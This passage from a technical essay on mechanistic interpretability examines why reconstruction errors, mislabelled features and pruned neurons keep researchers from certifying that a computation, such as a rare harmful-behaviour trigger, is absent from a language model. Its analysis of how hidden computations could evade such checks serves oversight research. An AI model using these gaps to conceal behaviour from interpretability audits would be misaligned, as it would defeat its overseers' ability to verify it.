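A low KL divergence after removing every error does give a bound. Let P be the original model's distribution over next tokens and Q the distribution without the errors. Take any event, such as "the next token is a plural verb", with probability p under P and q under Q. Sorting the tokens into two groups can't increase KL divergence, so

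KL(P‖Q) ≥ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≥ 2(p − q)²

To see why the last step holds, keep p fixed and move q away from it. The middle and right-hand expressions both start at zero. The middle one grows at a rate of |q − p| / (q(1 − q)) and the right-hand one at a rate of 4|q − p|. Since q(1 − q) is never more than 1/4, the middle one always grows at least as fast. Rearranging gives Pinsker's inequality:

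|p − q| ≤ √(KL/2)

For one token, a divergence of 0.02 nats therefore limits the change in any event's probability to √0.01 = 0.1. Over a longer continuation, the per-token divergences, averaged over text the original model would write, add up. At 0.02 nats each, 100 tokens come to 2 nats, and the limit becomes √1 = 1, which rules out nothing. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which is tighter for large divergences, gives √(1 − e⁻²) ≈ 0.93, which is hardly better. Keeping the limit at 0.1 over 100 tokens would require an average divergence of 0.0002 nats per token.

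The dictionaries discussed so far are far from this. The GPT-2 transcoders trained further to reduce KL divergence reached 0.20 nats, which allows a single token's probability to change by 0.32. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tested eight layers of Llama-3-8B, and only layer 30 had a divergence below 2 nats. Its divergence of 0.77 nats allows a change of 0.62 from dropping the error at that layer alone.

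A limit of 0.1 nats may also be too loose for the behavior being studied. Suppose the original model takes some harmful action 1% of the time, and the model without the error terms takes it 0.1% of the time. The error terms then account for nine tenths of the harmful actions, but that difference contributes only 0.014 nats.

Joint removal also tests only one subset of the errors, so using it to claim absence requires assuming that no important errors cancel. Adversarial removal and random subsets can test this assumption but can't prove it for a large model.

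### Inputs nobody has tested

A prompt fails if removing the error terms changes the output by more than ε. If prompts fail at rate p, then n random prompts all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Ameisen and colleagues used an evaluation set of 260 prompts. If none of 260 random prompts failed, the 95% upper confidence limit on p would be about 3/260, or 1.2%.

That result is respectable for typical behavior, but a model that answers a million such prompts a day could still fail on 12,000 of them. A trigger that appears in one prompt in a million has a 0.026% chance of turning up among 260, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require about 3 million prompts.

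Averages hide rare inputs even more. With 10,000 text sequences, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal could bound the average loss of Llama-3-8B to within 0.21 bits of the measured value. One bad sequence in 10,000 could raise the average by less than a hundredth of that margin.

These calculations also assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but people trying to get a model to misbehave choose their prompts deliberately. Dictionaries also tend to do worst on unusual prompts, such as the malware request in scrambled capitals. A low failure rate on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence about the prompts for which people most want absence claims.

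Sampling is unnecessary if D is small enough to test completely. For example, there are only 10,000 possible prompts for adding two numbers below 100, and Ameisen and colleagues chose to study addition partly because they could record each feature's activity on all of them. A claim of absence about the error terms is realistic on such a set, but it would cover only prompts in that exact format.

### Errors that are present but not needed

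If removing the error terms does no harm on any input in D, the model did not need them on those inputs. The error terms could still have contained the computation if the labelled features also contained it.

This kind of redundancy seems common for factual recall. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Someone who only wants to predict the unmodified model can ignore a spare copy in the error terms, but someone who plans to suppress a behavior through its features can't, because the copy may take over. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, found that SAE residuals can carry enough information to sustain a behavior after an intervention on the features has suppressed it.

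One can test whether the errors hold a spare copy of a computation by disabling the known features and checking whether the errors sustain the behavior. The earlier experiment by Marks and colleagues, which set a few nodes of the agreement circuit to their average values, was a test of this kind, and its result counts against a full spare copy in the errors. The method works only for computations that have known features.

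A harmless removal can also hide the fact that the error contains the model's actual mechanism. An example in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) can be adapted to show this. A model has activation (2, 0, 1) on input A and (0, 0, 0) on input B, and its output is the sum of the second and third coordinates. The output is therefore 1 on A and 0 on B, and the difference comes entirely from the third coordinate. Now suppose a dictionary has a single feature, in the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2:

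| | Activation on A | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 0, 1) | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Reconstruction | (1, 1, 0) | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Error | (1, −1, 1) | −1 + 1 = 0 |

Removing the error or shrinking it by any factor doesn't change the output on either input, so an adversary that masks whole error nodes wouldn't find a problem. But the third coordinate, which produces the original model's output, is entirely in the error. The feature reads the first coordinate, which the model ignores, and writes part of it into the second, which is normally inactive. Swapping the feature's value between A and B changes the output as expected, so an intervention would appear to confirm that the model uses the feature.

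Another approach is to train a probe (a simple classifier or regression) to predict H from the error. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but a probe can also fail because it is too simple. Shi and colleagues give an example with two rarely active features stored in one number, f₁ − f₂. The best linear probe explains half the variance of each feature. But a decoder that assigns positive values to the first feature and negative values to the second recovers both almost perfectly, and fails only when both are active.

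### Features with the wrong label

Even if the error terms were exactly zero, a claim of absence about the whole model would still depend on reading the features correctly. Ameisen and colleagues call the gap between a feature's label and what it represents another major source of error. They write that most of their labels are much too coarse to account for exactly when a feature is active.

They found this even with addition, where they could check their labels against every case. From examples alone, they had taken one feature to represent sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labels to be less reliable for subjects such as refusal, where nobody can list every case.

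Misleading feature labels can directly produce false claims of absence. Suppose one feature direction, w₁, represents words that start with S, and another, w₂, represents the word "short". On "short", an SAE could activate both features to reconstruct w₁ + w₂. It could also add w₁ to the second feature's output and leave the first inactive. Both arrangements reconstruct the sum exactly, but the second, which researchers call absorption, uses one active feature instead of two, so a penalty on feature activity favors it.

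Shi and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma-2-2B that seemed to represent words starting with S but did not activate on "short". Removing a feature specific to "short" lowered the score for the correct first letter, relative to the incorrect ones, by more than 6 logits, while removing any other feature changed it by less than 0.5 logits. Someone who saw that the "starts with S" feature was inactive could have wrongly concluded that the model wasn't using the first letter, and a better reconstruction would not have corrected the mistake.

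Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The model was clearly preparing to write "during" each time, but it used different features in different contexts. To claim that a computation is absent from the labelled part, one would have to rule out every feature that could be performing it under a different label.

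A convincing label isn't strong evidence that the label is correct, either. According to Shi and colleagues, an older study asked people to find patterns in the sentences that most strongly activated a direction in the language model BERT. Participants found patterns for 80% of the model's own coordinates and 82% of random directions, but for only 14% of random sets of sentences.

### Using the model without its error terms

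The best argument for a claim of absence is that the model behaves the same without its error terms on all relevant inputs. One can then analyze the model without those terms, and needn't know what they contain. Any computation this version lacks is unnecessary for the behavior, however the original model produces it. Shi and colleagues would grade this as functional substitution, the fourth of their six levels, which may be enough for someone who cares only about outputs. The sixth level requires an explanation to predict the effects of changes it was not fitted to.

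One can go further and deploy the model without its error terms. They are then absent by construction on every input, including rare triggers. Developers would still need sampling to check that the deployed model is useful and behaves well, but a computation hidden in the original model's error terms could no longer affect anyone. This seems to be the only way to get from a measurement on a limited set of prompts to a claim about error terms on all inputs.

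At the moment, the deployed model would be much worse than the original, as the 50% agreement of Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model suggests. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that even a reconstruction at layer 30 alone raised Llama-3-8B's average loss from 5.29 to 6.21 bits and changed its top token a third of the time. Chen and colleagues showed that retraining the surrounding layers can recover some of the lost performance, but retraining changes the weights, so the researchers would have to analyze the retrained model again.

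Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal offer the most formal version of this approach. They bound the original model's average loss by way of the model that runs on reconstructions:

original's loss ≤ reconstruction model's loss + gap between the two + allowance for unseen features + sampling margin

At layer 30, with 10,000 sequences, the terms are 6.21 + 0.92 + 0.05 + 0.75, or about 7.9 bits. A bound counts as informative if it is below 17 bits, the loss of a uniform guess. Layers 4 to 16 could not meet this criterion with any amount of data.

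The bound is valid, but this threshold is far too loose to support a claim of absence. Layer 20 passed with 450,000 sequences, although the reconstruction model's top token matched the original's only 36% of the time. The gap term also includes the average effect of dropping the error, so a large effect loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal note that measuring the original directly gives a tighter bound (5.50 bits at layer 30). They present their bound as a test of how much predictive behavior a reconstruction preserves, not as an account of the model's mechanisms.

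### Circuits built from neurons

Another way to remove error terms is to stop using dictionaries. An MLP layer's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions (plus any constant), so a description in terms of neurons leaves no reconstruction error on any input. Researchers mostly abandoned neurons because so many seemed polysemantic, but several groups returned to them in 2026.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For each of four sentence types, they ranked neurons with a gradient method on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the circuit on 40 other pairs. They first set every neuron outside the circuit to its average value, and found that about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. When they instead averaged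 the neurons in the circuit and left the others alone, almost none of the preference remained. This second test is useful for claims of absence because it would have revealed a full spare copy of the circuit among the other neurons.

But the other neurons are still a remainder. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons at each token position, and the test replaced nearly all of them with averages. Those averages preserve whatever the sentences have in common, and the score compares only two forms of a verb, so the remainder could do a lot that the test doesn't measure. Even if none of forty sentence pairs failed, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 7%.

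The size of the remainder depends on how much is pruned. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons are sparse, predictable units that can be described concisely. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites their finding that dropping the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised the loss by only 2.9%. Because that figure is an average, the loss could have risen much more on a few unusual tokens.

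Neurons can have misleading labels too. Shone and Dunlap describe one in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention John. Such cases may be fairly rare, since Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and estimates that about 2 to 4% of these sides in Qwen3-32B are not yet understood. The model has about 1.6 million MLP neurons, so even 2% is tens of thousands of places where an unrecognized computation could be.

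The pruned neurons are still easier to study than an error term. Each has known inputs and outputs, and a researcher can test it alone or in groups and trace what activates it. Neurons also compute the model's own function on unfamiliar prompts, whereas a transcoder may not. They therefore seem a more promising starting point than transcoders for establishing a broad absence claim about MLP layers, if one can be established, although a circuit of MLP neurons does not explain attention.

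No current method comes close to covering a whole model. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) states that no interpretability method gives a certified, complete account of a model's internal computation. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had historically aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved substantially towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misaligned reasoning that they don't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behavior. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*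 (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Much of this work can rely on presence claims, because an investigator who finds the cause of one unwanted action doesn't have to show that nothing else in the model could cause another.
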